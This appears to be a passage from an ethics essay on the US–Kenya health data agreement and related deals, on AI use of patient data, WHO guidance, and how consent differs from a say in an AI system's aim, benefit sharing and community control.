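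Zimbabwe rejected its health deal with the United States over data sharing. Zambia's negotiators reportedly questioned a promise to share data for up to 25 years in return for five years of aid, but Zambia signed in October. The announcement of Senegal's agreement included an assurance that the United States would get no access to private patient data. *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the American consumer group Public Citizen, shows 36 countries with agreements by October 2026, 25 of them in Africa. According to the list, the State Department has posted several of the main texts but not the data-sharing agreements, which makes it hard for patients in those countries to know what their governments have promised.

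### What the Kenyan text allows AI to do

African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) reports that the Trump administration increasingly wants to tie aid to data that American companies can use to train AI. Kenya's framework neither confirms nor rules this out. It does mention AI, but as something to build into Kenya's own health systems:

- disease surveillance, including within TaifaCare, the software that Kenya is installing in its clinics and hospitals
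- clinical care, including machine learning that helps staff make decisions
- forecasts of which medicines and supplies the country will need

The United States planned to spend $175 million on data systems. No clause in the framework permits or forbids training other AI models on the data.

Paragraph 11.1 comes closest to answering this question. Neither government is expected to use information for a new purpose without the written consent of the government that provided it. An American agency that wanted to train a commercial model on Kenyan totals would need permission from Kenya's government, but not from any patient.

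Munga and Mosero write that the deal has no binding limits on secondary use. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, say that it prohibits uses beyond its stated purposes but that Kenya may have no way to check or enforce this. Two of them work for KELIN, which had campaigned on the issue. The framework does contain these limits, but paragraph 19.1 states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. According to KELIN, the High Court judge nonetheless called it a binding agreement. If she was right, the limits may have had more force than the text suggests, at least until she struck the deal down.

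In JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US*, the legal scholar Shirley Genga credits the data-sharing agreement with putting Kenyan law first but finds nothing in it about AI identifying people from aggregate data. The agreement also lacks rules for what a model has learned. A government can delete a table of figures when an agreement ends but keep a model trained on it. Kenya would have supplied data for seven years, according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*, although the framework itself was to run for five.

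### WHO guidance

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) treats valid informed consent and data protection as part of respecting people's autonomy. In 2024 WHO added guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in text, images and other data and perform many different tasks. These models are hard to fit into older consent rules because their developers can't list every use in advance. WHO warns that companies may have trained them on personal data without a proper legal basis, and that people may find it hard to have their data corrected or erased.

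The 2024 guidance also recommends that patients and others directly or indirectly affected by a model take part in its design from the early stages. It calls for independent auditors to examine large-scale systems after release and publish results for different groups of users. WHO can't force anyone to follow this advice. But early involvement would go further than asking permission for data, since patients could comment on what developers are trying to build.

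### Permission to use data and the choice of an aim

Asha and Bina, from the earlier example, could have signed the same consent form. If the planner changes the reward so that Asha gets the call instead of Bina, neither woman's data changes and neither has to sign a new form. Their consent allowed the programme to learn how each responds to a call, but it did not cover whose response should count for more.

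The same is true of preference-based fine-tuning on ARMMAN's data. The simulations relied on the women's records, but a language model supplied the comparisons. A woman could fully understand and accept the use of her records without having expressed any of the preferences used in the fine-tuning.

An AI system could be given one of the targets in Kenya's framework as its aim, such as raising the share of pregnant women who make a fourth antenatal visit from 51.7% to 61% by 2030. Kenya could qualify for extra money in 2027 or 2028 if it meets all of that year's targets of this kind, along with those for outbreaks. Suppose a clinic's software has to choose between helping 30 nearby women make their fourth visit and helping 10 remote women make their first. Only the nearby women's visits would count towards the target, so software built to maximise progress on it would choose them. The remote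 women could lose out even if they had consented to every use of their records.

Consent puts some limits on what data can be used for. Specific consent names a purpose, and tiered consent lets a woman exclude companies. If most of ARMMAN's mothers refused to let software choose who gets calls, the programme might have to drop the idea. But consent only lets mothers accept or refuse a use, not say which women should get priority.

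If one woman in 7,668 withholds her data, the model barely changes. The programme can then rank her using what it has learned from other women or leave her out of the calls altogether. If the women who distrust the software are the ones who refuse, the software will learn only from those who trust it. A woman who needs HIV medicine also can't easily refuse to share her data if the arrangement that pays for the medicine depends on it.

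Consent and a say in the aim can come apart in either direction:

| | Beneficiaries helped to choose the aim | Others chose the aim |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed to the use of their data | Mothers set the priorities for calls and allow the programme to train on their records | ARMMAN's simulations, in which planners' commands set the priorities |
| Nobody asked about their data | Mothers set the priorities, but the programme trains on records without telling them | A company buys clinic records and builds software to sell more appointments |

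The case in the bottom left cell still wrongs the mothers, even if the software does exactly what they wanted. Consent protects a woman's control over information about herself, and a good aim doesn't make up for ignoring it.

### Would benefit sharing or community control help?

Benefit sharing gives the people or countries that supply data part of what others gain from it. Munga and Mosero list vaccines, diagnostics, technology transfer and research partnerships as possible benefits, and criticise the Kenyan deal for leaving them to later negotiation. Benefit sharing is a reasonable demand, because it would be unfair if Kenyan patients helped to create a diagnostic tool that Kenyan clinics couldn't afford.

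The San have tried benefit sharing. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research patented an appetite suppressant from hoodia, a plant the San had long chewed to hold off hunger. Under a 2003 agreement, the San were to receive 6% of the council's royalties and 8% of its milestone payments, which companies make when a product reaches certain stages. Unilever gave up on its hoodia products in 2008, and the San received little money. Even with good sales, the agreement would have given the San a share of the income from slimming products that other people had decided to develop. A fund for ARMMAN's mothers could similarly pay for more nurses without changing the reward function. Benefit sharing would change the system's aim only if it gave the mothers some control, such as engineers' time to build what they asked for.

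Community control can do more, depending on when it begins. A village assembly asked to approve a study that has already been designed can only accept or reject it. The San code asks researchers to develop the idea with the community while the aim is still open. The Consumers Federation of Kenya wanted something similar for health data, with consumer representatives involved. "Decision-making informed by Kenyan health data must be public, auditable and jointly supervised," it said. The civil society statement that KELIN published called for continuing consultation with tuberculosis survivors and people living with HIV about the design of data systems.

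National ownership of health data is a weak substitute for patients' consent. Maleche and colleagues warn of "data ownership without control", meaning that Kenya might own the data but be unable to stop its misuse. Even if Kenya had full control, patients could still be unable to stop misuse of their data, because their government would decide what to build, as it did with the means test for health insurance.

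Community leaders may ignore women, young people or those with a stigmatised illness, and a woman may not want a council to decide about her HIV records. Community approval should therefore supplement individual consent. ARMMAN's mothers have no council, so the programme would first have to set up a panel of mothers. A mother who refuses to share her data should still be eligible for the panel, because the software's aim affects whether she gets a call.
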